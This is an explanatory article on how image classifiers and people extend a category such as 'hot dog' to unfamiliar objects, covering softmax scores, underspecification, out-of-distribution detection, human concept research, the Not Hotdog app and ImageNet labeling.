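# How Image Classifiers Extend Visual Categories to New Combinations: The Hot Dog Concept and Others

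## The hot dog question and how an image classifier assigns a category

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and gives a score to each label in a list, such as "hot dog", "pretzel" and "bagel". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose internal numbers come from fitting them to a collection of example pictures. A label is the word or number attached to a picture in that collection, or the word that the classifier returns. A concept is the rule or understanding a person uses to decide what a label applies to, including in cases they have never met. The training collection includes labels but not the concepts behind them. It is hard to tell from ordinary pictures whether the network has learned anything close to the concept, because many different rules would give those pictures the same labels.

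Suppose every hot dog in the training photographs is a frankfurter in a split bun, and the classifier is then given a photograph of a sausage baked inside pretzel dough. The sausage has bread around it, but there is no bun, and the classifier has to decide whether to label it "hot dog". Extending a category means deciding whether it applies to an unfamiliar object like this one, and the training photographs don't settle how to do that.

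The example comes from the podcast AXRP. In September 2022 its host, Daniel Filan, interviewed Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, about "concept extrapolation", Armstrong's term for extending a concept defined in one setting to another where its usual features no longer occur together. The written summary of the episode, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, gives "does this picture contain a hot dog" as a sample concept and "a novel sausage-bread combination" as a sample difficulty. The conversation itself doesn't discuss either one, and its image examples are smiling faces and handwritten digits. The pretzel dough is just one example of what such a combination could be.

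### From the picture to the scores

The network receives a picture as a grid of pixels, each represented by three whole numbers between 0 and 255. Even a thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. In *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a lecture for Stanford's computer vision course, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) point out that all of these numbers change when the camera moves, which is why nobody has managed to write a rule for recognizing a cat directly from pixel values.

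Most of the network's computation therefore turns the grid, layer by layer, into a different list of numbers, called the representation. A feature is a property of the image, such as a bun or a colour, that a representation can record. One network that Dietterich and Guyer (2022) studied in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* had a representation of 384 numbers. These numbers have no names, and a single one can respond to a complicated mixture of patterns.

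In the last step, the network computes a score for each label. Each label has its own set of weights, one per number in the representation. The network multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products to get the score. It usually adds a constant too, which the example below omits.

In a toy version with four named features and invented values, the representation of the sausage in pretzel dough is 2 for "sausage", 0 for "split bun", 1 for "glazed crust" and 0 for "ring shape".

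| Label | Weight on sausage | Weight on split bun | Weight on glazed crust | Weight on ring shape | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot dog | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| pretzel | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| bagel | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Bagel, pretzel and "hotdog, hot dog, red hot" are separate classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to train and test classifiers. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) includes all three in its class list.

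### From the scores to probabilities

Scores of 4, 2 and 1 are awkward to interpret, so classifiers usually pass them through a function called softmax. It raises the number $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes everything positive, and then divides each result by the total, which makes the results sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

For the sausage in pretzel dough, $e^4$ is about 54.6, $e^2$ about 7.4 and $e^1$ about 2.7, which add up to about 64.7. Dividing each by the total gives roughly 0.84 for "hot dog", 0.11 for "pretzel" and 0.04 for "bagel". The classifier returns "hot dog", apparently with 84% confidence.

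The weights come from training. For each training picture, the training procedure computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. In the Stanford lecture's example, a picture of a cat gets a probability of only 0.13 for "cat", so the penalty is 2.04. A probability of 1 would give a penalty of zero. The procedure then slightly adjusts the weights in the last step and all the earlier layers to reduce the average penalty. The penalty depends only on how the labels in the list compare with one another on the training pictures, and it contains no term for what a hot dog is.

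Quite different weights can produce the same penalty. In the toy example, every ordinary hot dog has the representation 2, 2, 0, 0, with sausage and bun present in equal measure. The weights in the table give it a hot dog score of 8, but so would a weight of 4 on either the sausage or the bun and nothing on the other. The pretzels and bagels in training have neither sausage nor bun, so all three versions give them a hot dog score of 0 and can't be distinguished using the training pictures.

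The two sets of weights give different results for the pretzel dough example. With the sausage-only weights, the hot dog score is 8 and the probability of "hot dog" is above 0.99. With the bun-only weights, the score is 0, the probability is 0.09, and the classifier returns "pretzel" with a probability of about 0.67. This situation, in which several different rules fit the training data equally well, is called underspecification. A training run still ends with one set of weights, so something other than fit to the data has to determine which one. A common setting penalises large weights, which here would favour splitting the weight between sausage and bun (the squares of the weights add up to 8, against 16 for either of the alternatives). *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard term inductive bias for a method's tendency to favour some solutions over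 others. This bias comes from the training method, so it is not evidence of how anyone uses the words "hot dog".

### Why a high probability is not proof of familiarity

Softmax probabilities always sum to one over the labels in the list, so even when the toy classifier is given an aeroplane, it must divide the total among hot dog, pretzel and bagel, and one label will usually get more than the others. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), a review, describes the softmax layer as dividing the whole input space among a fixed number of classes, including regions that contain no training examples. The closest the toy classifier can get to "none of these" is a probability of one third for each label, and it isn't trained to give that answer for aeroplanes.

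An object outside the list sometimes gets low probabilities for every category, but it can also get a high one, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Subtracting 10 from each score in the example gives −6, −8 and −9, but the probabilities are still 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Dietterich and Guyer note that adding a constant to every score also leaves the training penalty unchanged. A probability of 0.84 can therefore mean that the picture matches "hot dog" well, or that it matches every category badly but "hot dog" slightly less badly.

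The raw scores carry some information that softmax discards. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six categories of small photographs and then tested it on four others. Pictures of known objects strongly activated about ten features on average, and pictures of new objects about six. Fewer active features tend to lower the top score, and Dietterich and Guyer argue that such systems detect new objects mainly by the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. In their comparisons, the highest raw score separated known from new objects a little better than the highest probability did. On ImageNet, with new categories chosen to be easy, the figures were 0.82 against 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With hard categories, they were only 0.73 against 0.72.

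A classifier that detects new objects by the absence of familiar features also treats a mostly hidden familiar object as new, because its features are missing too. And if an unfamiliar pastry lies next to an ordinary hot dog, Dietterich and Guyer's account predicts that the hot dog will activate all the usual features and the classifier will miss the pastry.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier trained only on its own categories need not learn the features that would distinguish other things from them. A cat-dog classifier may therefore confidently mislabel an aeroplane that has some feature separating cats from dogs. In one demonstration, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its representations of dogs and cats overlapped so heavily that a standard measure of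 distance from the training images scored 0.537 at telling the dogs from familiar pictures, barely above chance. They also tested 14 models trained on ImageNet and found that, with the cut-off set so that 95% of familiar pictures passed, on average more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures passed too.

A model can also be uncertain about which label fits an image, which is different from being uncertain about whether any label fits. Many ImageNet photographs contain several things on the label list, so models are rightly uncertain about which single label to return. Li and colleagues found that measures of uncertainty had trouble telling these ordinary pictures, of the kind the models were trained on, from pictures of new categories (about 0.6 on the same scale).

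For food, the worst cases are probably new items that closely resemble trained ones. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for classifiers' tendency to confuse new categories with similar trained ones at high confidence. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) also reports that many unknown objects receive a known label at very high probability when the known and unknown classes resemble each other. A sausage in pretzel dough closely resembles a hot dog. In the toy example, whether a cut-off at 0.9 would catch it depends on which of the three sets of weights training produced. The weights in the table give 0.84, so the picture gets flagged, but the sausage-only weights give more than 0.99, so it does not.

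One way to handle unfamiliar images is to set a probability cut-off below which the classifier assigns no category, but *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that this helps only somewhat. Another is to add a label for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with a network trained on keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra label. It worked on bottles and cans, which are like cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The extra label is one more category with its own training pictures, and it has the same trouble with unfamiliar images as the other categories.

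Classifiers could make better use of the features they already record. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose that small weights in the last step suppress features that don't help to separate the known labels but could have marked an object as unknown. The zero weight on "glazed crust" in the hot dog row of the toy table is an example. The crust is in the representation but doesn't affect the hot dog score. Their method uses this suppressed information and outperforms earlier methods across several network designs. However, it can only recover features that are in the representation, and the relevant feature is sometimes missing, as with Li and colleagues' dogs.

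### Four kinds of novelty

Researchers call an image out-of-distribution when it differs from the model's training images in a way that can affect the model's answer. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most researchers use the term for objects from new categories, while some also include familiar objects whose appearance has changed. It helps to separate four cases, because the question of how a category extends calls for a different answer in each.

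A familiar object can have a new appearance. A hot dog under blue stage lighting or in a pencil drawing is clearly still a hot dog. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong gives the example of a car in a new colour, which he places at the easy end of a continuum that runs to a change in one's basic picture of the world. In these cases the classifier should give its usual answer, not flag the picture as strange. Recognising familiar objects despite such changes can conflict with flagging images that really are strange. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be unsure about a broad set of outside images, its accuracy on familiar objects with an altered appearance fell by over 10%.

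Features that always occurred together in training can appear separately in a new image. A carrot in a split bun with mustard has the bun but not the sausage. If the classifier answers "hot dog", its score evidently depended on the bun or the mustard. A spurious correlation is a link between a label and an unintended feature that holds in training but fails elsewhere. Franklin and colleagues describe a medical case in which a system that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays was actually detecting chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. Patients who have not yet been treated have no drain, so the detector is useless for the people who most need it. The drain is obviously an unintended feature, but it is less obvious whether the bun is one, since a bun may well be part of what people mean by a hot dog.

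Known parts can also appear in a new combination, such as a frankfurter pushed through the hole of a bagel. The training pictures contained plenty of frankfurters and bagels, so only their arrangement is new. The toy classifier cannot detect this arrangement because its representation has just one number for the sausage and one for the ring. These numbers, and therefore the scores, are the same whether the sausage goes through the bagel or lies beside it on the plate. A real network's representation may or may not record the arrangement, and one has to test the network to find out.

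Finally, people themselves disagree about how to classify some objects. Some would call a corn dog (a sausage fried in batter on a stick) a kind of hot dog, and others would not. Armstrong says in the interview that an old concept sometimes has only one real successor and sometimes several; the everyday notion of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how warmth feels.

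An object can belong under more than one of these headings. The sausage in pretzel dough has no bun and combines the sausage with a crust that the training pictures showed only on pretzels, and people may well disagree about what to call it. If they do, neither "hot dog" at 0.84 nor "pretzel" at 0.67 is a straightforward error. Judging either answer requires knowing what people call the object and how far they agree.

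## How people name unfamiliar objects

In 1973 the American linguist William Labov published experiments in which he showed people line drawings of cup-like vessels and asked them to name each one. The first drawing showed an ordinary cup with one handle, about as wide as it was deep. Some later drawings showed wider vessels and others showed deeper ones. Almost everyone called the first vessel a cup. As the vessels got wider, more people said "bowl", but there was no single width at which everyone switched.

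Labov then showed people the same drawings and asked them to imagine the vessels holding coffee, mashed potatoes, or flowers. With mashed potatoes, people began to say "bowl" at a narrower width than with coffee, and with flowers they were more likely to call a deep vessel a vase.

He summed up the results for "cup" in a formula. People regularly use the word for a round container whose ratio of width to depth lies within a certain distance, $r_b$, of 1:

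$$\left|\frac{\text{width}}{\text{depth}} - 1\right| \le r_b, \qquad r_b = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \dots$$

Each $\alpha$ is a positive amount if the container has a particular feature and zero if it doesn't. The features include a single handle, an opaque vitreous material such as china, and use for food, for liquid food and for hot liquid food. Suppose, using invented amounts, that the handle, the china and the food add 0.1 each, and that liquid food and hot liquid food add 0.2 each. A china vessel with a handle and coffee in it has all five features, for a total of 0.7, so people reliably call it a cup until it is 1.7 times as wide as it is deep. With mashed potatoes in it, the total is only 0.3 and the limit is 1.3. If the vessel is 1.5 times as wide as it is deep, people therefore reliably call it a cup when it holds coffee but not when it holds mashed potatoes.

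This is a weighted sum, much like the one in the last step of an image classifier. However, three of the five features concern what the vessel is for, which a drawing of an empty vessel doesn't show. A classifier that receives only the picture gives the same scores to the same pixels every time, so it can't switch from "cup" to "bowl", as people do, when only the imagined contents change. Labov thought the difficulty lay in the objects as well as the words. *Word Meanings*, a review of the arguments over definitions, quotes his complaint that objects "shift with even greater rapidity". The same is probably true of food. People might well use one name for a sausage in pretzel dough at a hot dog stand and another in a bakery.

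### Shape, function and language

Young children rely heavily on shape when they extend a new word to other objects. In 1988 Landau, Smith and Jones showed two- and three-year-olds an odd object, called it "a dax", and asked which other objects were daxes. The children tended to choose objects of the same shape, even if the size or material differed. Psychologists call this preference the shape bias.

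Children don't name objects by appearance alone. When an experimenter demonstrates what a new artefact does, four-year-olds will extend its name to objects with the same function, even if another object looks more like it, provided the function explains how the artefact is built. Many of the studies that found no role for function used artificial objects whose function had no evident connection to their structure. *Cups and glasses*, a study of how children aged 3 to 12 named and sorted 25 drinking vessels, started from the hypothesis that children first draw sharp boundaries using one or two visible properties and only later learn that the boundaries are vague.

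Adults who speak different languages can agree about which objects are alike and still name them differently. Barbara Malt and colleagues tested this in 1999 with 60 ordinary containers, mostly kinds kept in a kitchen or bathroom. Speakers of American English, Argentinian Spanish and Mandarin Chinese named the containers and sorted them by similarity. The three groups agreed closely on similarity but much less on names. Chinese speakers used one name for a large group of objects that English speakers divided mainly between "bottle" and "jar", while Spanish speakers used several names for the objects that English speakers called "bottles". Names for furniture also differ. English has different names for a seat for one person (a chair) and a seat for several (a sofa), whereas Chinese has different names for hard seats and upholstered ones.

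Malt's findings on containers suggest that, to name objects correctly, a classifier would need more than a representation that places them as close together or as far apart as people do. It would also need to learn the naming habits of a particular language, which partly come from that language's history. Someone who knew exactly how alike two containers look to people still couldn't tell from that whether English speakers call both of them bottles.

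### Why "hot dog" gives no clue and "sausage-bread" does

Conceptual combination is psychologists' term for working out what a phrase means from the concepts its words stand for. This is easy with "red apple", which means something that is both red and an apple. It fails with "hot dog", because people can't work out from "hot" and "dog" that the phrase means a sausage in a bun.

Hampton's research survey *Conceptual combination* (1996) explains how a phrase becomes a fixed item of vocabulary. A speaker coins a new pair of words, listeners work out the meaning, and with frequent use people come to learn the pair whole. Its meaning can then drift away from its parts. The words "bull ring", for instance, suggest the ring in a bull's nose, but the phrase means an arena for bullfights. A learner therefore has to learn what "hot dog" means from examples or an explanation, just as they would a single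 word. A classifier also learns it from examples, and the two English words in the label give it no extra help.

"Sausage-bread" is new enough that a listener has to guess its meaning. It could be bread with a sausage inside, bread shaped like a sausage, bread for eating with sausages, or a loaf made from sausage meat. Wisniewski and Gentner (1991), in *On the Combinatorial Semantics of Noun Pairs*, call this relational ambiguity, meaning that both words are clear but the relation between them is not. For example, an "elephant tie" could be a tie that a circus elephant wears or a tie with an elephant on it. No general rule for interpreting the first word resolves the ambiguity, since a flower man sells flowers, a flower garden contains them, and a flower painting depicts them.

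People understand some noun pairs more easily than others. Wisniewski found that they understood "jacket box" faster than "jacket fork". A box can hold almost anything, including a jacket, but people can do very little to a jacket with a fork. Bread can also enclose many fillings, which is perhaps why "bread with a sausage inside" comes to mind first.

Listeners also use what they know about the world to add features that neither word implies. Hampton describes how people tend to give a "beach bicycle" wide tyres because they realise that ordinary wheels would sink into sand. Someone who has never seen sausage-bread could similarly infer that the baker must put the sausage in before baking, so the dough will have no split along the top. A toy classifier with one weight for "sausage" and one for "split bun" cannot make this inference.

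### Members of the combination that are not members of the part

Even when a phrase's meaning is clear from its words, people don't combine categories logically. If school furniture is a kind of furniture, everything that counts as school furniture should count as furniture. Hampton asked people to classify desks, chairs, blackboards and other objects. They accepted some as "school furniture" but not as "furniture", even though they agreed that school furniture is a type of furniture. When he then offered a choice between "All school furniture is also furniture" and "Some school furniture is not furniture", many picked the second, evidently seeing no contradiction.

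The effect also appears when the wording is explicit. Chess is a very typical game and a doubtful sport, yet people were more willing to put it among "sports which are also games" than among "sports". Fuzzy logic handles degrees of membership by letting a statement be partly true, and its simplest rule for "and" takes the lower of the two values. If chess is a game to degree 1 and a sport to degree 0.4 (again invented numbers), this rule makes it a sport which is also a game to degree 0.4. Hampton's participants behaved more as if they averaged the two values, which would give 0.7.

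One of Hampton's experiments suggests that careless answers don't explain this. He used cartoon faces that were clearly children's but whose expressions were on the border between happy and sad. The more typical a face was of a child, the more likely people were to call it a "happy child". If people had decided "child" and "happy" separately, each as a yes or no, extra childishness couldn't have made any difference. A very happy expression, however, didn't make up for doubt about whether a face belonged to a child or an adult.

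According to Hampton, people blend the prototypes of the two categories and judge how closely the object resembles the blend, rather than checking two lists of members. A prototype is a summary of what a typical member is like. For "pet bird", the blend takes its location (in the home) from "pet" and its covering (feathers) from "bird". A canary can be closer to this blend than to the typical pet or the typical bird.

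Hampton reports that people agreed that car seats are chairs and that chairs are furniture, but not that car seats are furniture. If the same holds for food, somebody could call the sausage in pretzel dough a "pretzel dog", agree that a pretzel dog is a kind of hot dog, and deny that this object is a hot dog. The popular argument about whether a hot dog is a sandwich may arise partly for the same reason, since a person can accept each step from "bread around a filling" to "sandwich" and still reject the conclusion. A labelling scheme in the form of a strict tree, where each category lies wholly inside the one above it, can't represent these answers.

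### Learning a word from a few examples

People can't work out the meaning of "hot dog" from its parts, so they have to decide how far to extend the term from the hot dogs they have seen, usually without being told what isn't one. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues use Bayesian inference to explain how people do this. In their account, a learner starts with some degree of belief in each possible meaning and revises it according to how well that meaning predicts the examples.

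Jia, Abbott and colleagues, in *Visual Concept Learning* (2013), applied the theory to photographs. In their version each candidate meaning $h$ is a set of kinds of object, and $|h|$ is the number of kinds in the set. If the examples are random draws from the true set, each one has probability $1/|h|$ under any meaning that includes it. For $n$ examples that all fit, the belief in $h$ is

$$P(h \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(h) \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n$$

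where $P(h)$ is the prior, the belief before any examples. A meaning that leaves out even one of the examples drops to zero. Smaller sets gain on larger ones with every example that fits both, and this is the size principle.

Suppose "frankfurter in a split bun" covers 10 kinds of item and "any sausage in bread" covers 50. Three examples, all frankfurters in split buns, have a probability of $1/10^3$, or one in 1,000, under the narrow meaning and $1/50^3$, or one in 125,000, under the broad one. The examples are therefore $5^3$, or 125, times as likely under the narrow meaning. Under the broad meaning, it would be an odd coincidence for all three to be frankfurters in split buns.

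Only the broad meaning includes the sausage in pretzel dough. With equal priors, the learner gives it a 1 in 6 chance of being a hot dog after one example and a 1 in 126 chance after three. The prior that Jia and colleagues used, which is proportional to $|h|e^{-|h|/200}$, would initially favor the broad meaning by about 4 to 1. After three examples, the odds for the narrow meaning would then be about 31 to 1 instead of 125 to 1, and the sausage in pretzel dough would have about a 3% chance of being a hot dog. If any of the three examples had been a sausage in pretzel dough, the narrow meaning would be impossible and the learner would have to choose the broad one.

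Ordinary classifier training ignores how large a category is. A million more ordinary hot dogs wouldn't help the toy classifier choose between its sausage-only and bun-only weights. A Bayesian learner, however, would treat the absence of other sausage-and-bread items as evidence.

That evidence depends on the assumption that the examples are drawn at random. If they all come from a stadium that sells nothing but frankfurters in buns, the learner would see the same three items whichever meaning was correct, and the ratio of 125 to 1 would fall to 1 to 1. This seems to me the weakest point in applying the theory to photo collections, because people don't photograph or upload food at random.

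The Bayesian account describes people fairly well when experimenters choose the examples. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) showed participants three toy Dalmatians, three assorted toy dogs or three assorted toy animals, told them that these were "Feps", and asked them to pick out the other Feps. They measured how far participants extended the word, and the results supported the Bayesian account.

Jia and colleagues repeated the exercise at scale with ImageNet, whose categories form a tree. For the category "blueberry", the levels were blueberry, berry, edible fruit and natural object. Participants saw five photographs from one level and judged whether each of twenty others belonged to the same concept. Five participants judged each of the 4,000 sets. A system that combined an image classifier with the size principle predicted people's answers with an average precision of 72.8 out of 100, compared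 with 61.7 for the best method without the size principle. Replacing the classifier's guesses with the true category of every photograph raised the figure to 76.2, so some of the error came from misrecognised pictures. The classifier's first guess was right only 41% of the time, which is poor by current standards.

They also compared participants with an imaginary perfect classifier, which accepted every photograph from the ImageNet category the examples came from and rejected all others. Participants instead became gradually less willing to extend the concept as the photographs got further from the examples. A system can therefore be correct by the dataset's categories and still extend a concept differently from how people do.

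### How far people agree

The participants didn't fully agree with one another. When Jia and colleagues compared one person's answers with those of the other four, that person scored about 75 out of 100 on a measure that accounts for both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected photographs. Their system scored 67 on the same measure. Participants earned five cents for each set, which took about a minute, so haste may explain some of their disagreement, but probably not all of it.

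Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, estimated how many versions of a common concept people hold. They asked people how similar various animals or politicians were to one another, and which descriptions applied to them. They then grouped people whose answers matched. To estimate the total number of groups, including those their sample had missed, they used a method ecologists use to estimate how many species live in a place. They estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty versions of their meaning. For example, participants disagreed about whether seals are graceful (Medical Xpress, 2023).

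Two people can disagree about how graceful or how whale-like a penguin is and still point to the same animals at the zoo, so ten to thirty versions of "penguin" doesn't mean that people would pick out ten to thirty different sets of birds. Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept* describes how the team sidestepped the debate about what concepts are. The count reflects what people associate with a concept and what they find similar to it more than where they draw its boundaries. Still, the variation suggests that people who agree on every ordinary hot dog may disagree about an odd one, because they have different ideas of what makes something a hot dog.

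The finding can be consistent with Malt's, in which speakers of three languages agreed closely about similarity, because Malt compared whole groups and averaging hides differences between individuals. Marti and colleagues cite an older warning that the "average person" in such data may not resemble any actual participant.

Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019) reported in *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings* that people are also poor judges of how widely others share their concepts. So when one person labels the sausage in pretzel dough without hesitation, that is weak evidence that the next person would choose the same label.

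### One right answer or a spread of answers

One view is that there is a correct answer about which objects a word covers, and that people disagree because some are better at finding it than others. This is quite plausible for natural kinds. An animal may be a tiger because of something in its cells, whatever people call it. For artefacts, some psychologists give the same role to the maker's intention, so that an object is a chair if its designer meant it to be one. On that view, the sausage in pretzel dough is a hot dog if the baker meant to make one, and a photograph can provide only clues to the baker's intention.

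Hampton et al. consider the evidence for such deeper factors strong, but they also cite studies in which people still classified artefacts by physical appearance. Current use can also move an object into a different category from the one its maker had in mind. Differences between languages are even harder to explain by the maker's intention, because a jar's name in another language may group it with different objects even though the intention is the same.

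Braisby and Franks (1997) offer another defense of definite answers. They argue that categories seem vague largely because experimenters leave out the context, so each person supplies their own. A television may count as furniture to someone planning the look of a living room but not to someone counting electrical sockets. If they are right, people should agree once the question is clear enough. Labov's results with coffee and mashed potatoes show that context can move a category's boundary. However, people told to classify borderline items for a practical or quasi-legal purpose disagreed with each other about as much as people given no purpose.

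The other view is that beyond the clear cases there is only a spread of judgements. Hampton's threshold model shows how this spread could arise. Each person accepts an object as a member of a category when it is similar enough to the prototype, but people differ in how much similarity they require. If the sausage in pretzel dough has a similarity of 0.7 to the typical hot dog, someone with a threshold of 0.6 will call it a hot dog and someone with a threshold of 0.8 won't, even though they see the same resemblance. The model also accounts for agreement. In one study, all 44 participants accepted ostriches as birds, despite finding them very untypical, because even an ostrich's similarity to the prototype was above everyone's threshold. In a later paper on vagueness, Hampton relates graded membership to boundaries that a community creates and maintains through its use of language.

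Some answers can be wrong even when people's judgements vary. A person who mistakes the sausage for a carrot has made an error about the object, and it would be strange to treat that as another version of the concept. For the odd cases, though, the evidence seems to favour a range of answers over a single correct one. Something would have to determine the single answer, and neither the maker's intention nor a clearer question has reliably done so.

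How one would grade a classifier depends on whether an object has one right name or a spread of names. With one right name, "hot dog" at 0.84 is either right or wrong. With a spread, the natural target is the share of people who give each name. Suppose 60 people in 100 call the sausage in pretzel dough a hot dog and 40 call it a pretzel. The toy classifier's probabilities of 0.84 and 0.11 then give an average training penalty of about 0.99 over the hundred answers, while probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give about 0.67, the lowest possible. Ordinary training would therefore push a classifier towards the human spread if the training data included all hundred answers. If the data included only the majority answer, training would push the probability of "hot dog" towards 1, even though 40 people said "pretzel".

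## What the label "hot dog" covers in an app and in ImageNet

Most image collections give each picture one label, and few record how many people would have named the object differently. Whoever builds the collection decides how to label doubtful objects. In 2017 the American broadcaster HBO released Not Hotdog, a phone app based on a joke in its comedy series *Silicon Valley*. The user points the phone at something, and the app classifies it as "a hotdog… Or a not hotdog", as developer Tim Anglade put it in his forum post *How HBO Silicon Valley built "Not Hotdog"*.

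According to HackerNoon's *Building Not Hotdog with Turi Create and Core ML in an Afternoon*, Anglade built a prototype within hours by using a Google online image recognition service. But he wanted the app to work offline, and that took him several months.

Code that he posted on GitHub as timanglade defines a small network called "deepdog". The code doesn't mention the app, but the name and the design both fit it. At its default size, the network reduces a picture to a representation of 1,024 numbers and computes a single score, $s$, from them in the usual way, with a weight for each number and a constant. A function called the sigmoid then turns the score into a probability of "hotdog":

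$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

A score of 0 gives "hotdog" a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives about 0.88, and a score of −2 gives about 0.12. "Not hotdog" has no weights of its own and gets the remaining probability.

Unlike the toy classifier with its three foods, this design has a label that fits an aeroplane, but how well that label works depends on its training pictures, as with any label for "anything else". In *Issue 49* of the newsletter *Import AI*, Clark quotes Anglade as saying that he downloaded pictures manually and checked ones he already had, including his own holiday and food photographs, and that this took "days upon days". Pictures gathered this way partly reflect where one person travels and eats.

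### How negative examples move the boundary

Negative examples, the pictures labelled "not hotdog", affect the boundary of the category as much as the hot dogs do. In the toy features from earlier, a hot dog has 2 for "sausage" and 2 for "split bun", a plain sausage has 2 and 0, an empty bun has 0 and 2, and an armchair has 0 and 0. A corn dog has the same values as a plain sausage if we ignore the batter. Suppose training finds the smallest weights that give every "hotdog" picture a score of at least 2 and every "not hotdog" picture a score of −2 or lower. The sausage in pretzel dough also has a glazed crust, but no training picture here has one, so the crust gets no weight.

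| Labelled "hotdog" | Labelled "not hotdog" | Weight on sausage | Weight on bun | Constant | Probability of "hotdog" for sausage in pretzel dough | Probability of "hotdog" for empty bun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot dogs | armchairs | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| hot dogs | armchairs, plain sausages | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| hot dogs | armchairs, plain sausages, empty buns | 2 | 2 | −6 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
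| hot dogs, corn dogs | armchairs, empty buns | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

With only armchairs as negative examples, the classifier gives the sausage in pretzel dough about a 50% chance of being a hot dog. Adding plain sausages teaches it that a sausage alone isn't enough, but also moves all the weight to the bun, so it accepts empty buns. It requires both a sausage and a bun only when the negative examples include both plain sausages and empty buns. Counting corn dogs as hot dogs instead raises the score for the sausage in pretzel dough, which the classifier now accepts at 0.88. All four rows use the same ordinary hot dogs. A real network's results would be less clear-cut because training also changes the representation, but the choice and labeling of examples would push it in the same directions.

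Hobbyists who rebuilt the app used different definitions of "hot dog". *Building The Hotdog/Not-Hotdog Classifier From HBO's Silicon Valley*, published in Towards Data Science, took its hot dog images from ImageNet searches for "hotdog", "frankfurter" and "chili-dog", so a frankfurter with no bun could count as a hot dog. Its "not hotdog" images came from searches for "pets", "furniture", "people" and "food", chosen because people would be most likely to photograph those things with such an app. Another remake, Eric Spencer's *Not Hotdog*, counted both bratwursts and hot dog buns as "not hotdog". A classifier with a perfect score on one collection could therefore make errors on the other.

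On 3,415 ordinary test pictures, Spencer's classifier had an accuracy of 94.8%, only slightly above the 92.6% it would have scored by always answering "not hotdog". It found 61% of the hot dogs. Spencer also tested it on 150 pictures of kinds he had kept out of training, including lookalikes. Fourteen of them counted as hot dogs (twelve chili dogs and two others), and the classifier found three. It rejected all 40 dachshunds but accepted 6 of 40 bratwursts and 9 of 40 hot dog buns. It accepted the buns about as often as the chili dogs, which suggests that it had learned very little about what separates the two. Its accuracy on this set was 81.3%, below the 90.7% it would have scored by always answering "not hotdog".

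The closest items in Spencer's set to a sausage in pretzel dough are six sausage rolls, and the classifier rejected all of them. But it rejected 87% of the whole set, and if it had rejected that share at random, it would still have had about a 42% chance of rejecting all six. The rejections are therefore little evidence that it had learned to require a bun.

### How a picture got its label in ImageNet

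ImageNet did not require a separate collection of "not hot dog" pictures. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), it contains over 14 million pictures in more than 20,000 categories. The categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. From 2010, an annual competition used 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million pictures. In most papers, "ImageNet" refers to this smaller version, ImageNet-1k. WordNet defines the class "hotdog, hot dog, red hot" as a frankfurter served hot on a bun.

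ImageNet's builders searched for pictures of each category and then paid crowd workers to check the results. According to Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, a worker saw a picture with one proposed label and confirmed or rejected it, rather than choosing among a thousand labels. If a photograph of a stadium tray with a hot dog and a pretzel turned up in a search for hot dogs, the worker would see a hot dog and confirm that label, whereas a search for pretzels would have led to the label "pretzel". Volkov and colleagues write that the search query typically determined the label, which often didn't name the most prominent object in the picture.

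The search matters even more for doubtful objects. Suppose five workers vote on each picture and the majority decides. If 60% of people accept "hot dog" for the sausage in pretzel dough and 40% accept "pretzel", the picture has a 68% chance of passing the check after a search for hot dogs and a 32% chance after a search for pretzels. A picture that fails the check doesn't enter the class, and if it passes, the collection has no record that many people would have disagreed with the label.

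A rejected picture doesn't become a negative example either. The only negative examples for "hot dog" are the pictures in the other 999 classes. These include cheeseburgers, bagels and pretzels, but no class covers plain sausages, corn dogs or empty hot dog buns. Cheeseburgers have a bun but no frankfurter, so they should train a classifier to rely on the sausage, as empty buns do in the toy table. Hardly any negative examples train it to rely on the bun, so an ImageNet classifier may well label a plate of plain sausages "hot dog".

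### What the audits found

Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, who ran the ImageNet competition, estimated in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) that 99.7% of the labels were right. Later audits have been much less favourable. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) lists wrong labels, classes with overlapping or ambiguous definitions, duplicate pictures, and differences between the training and evaluation pictures.

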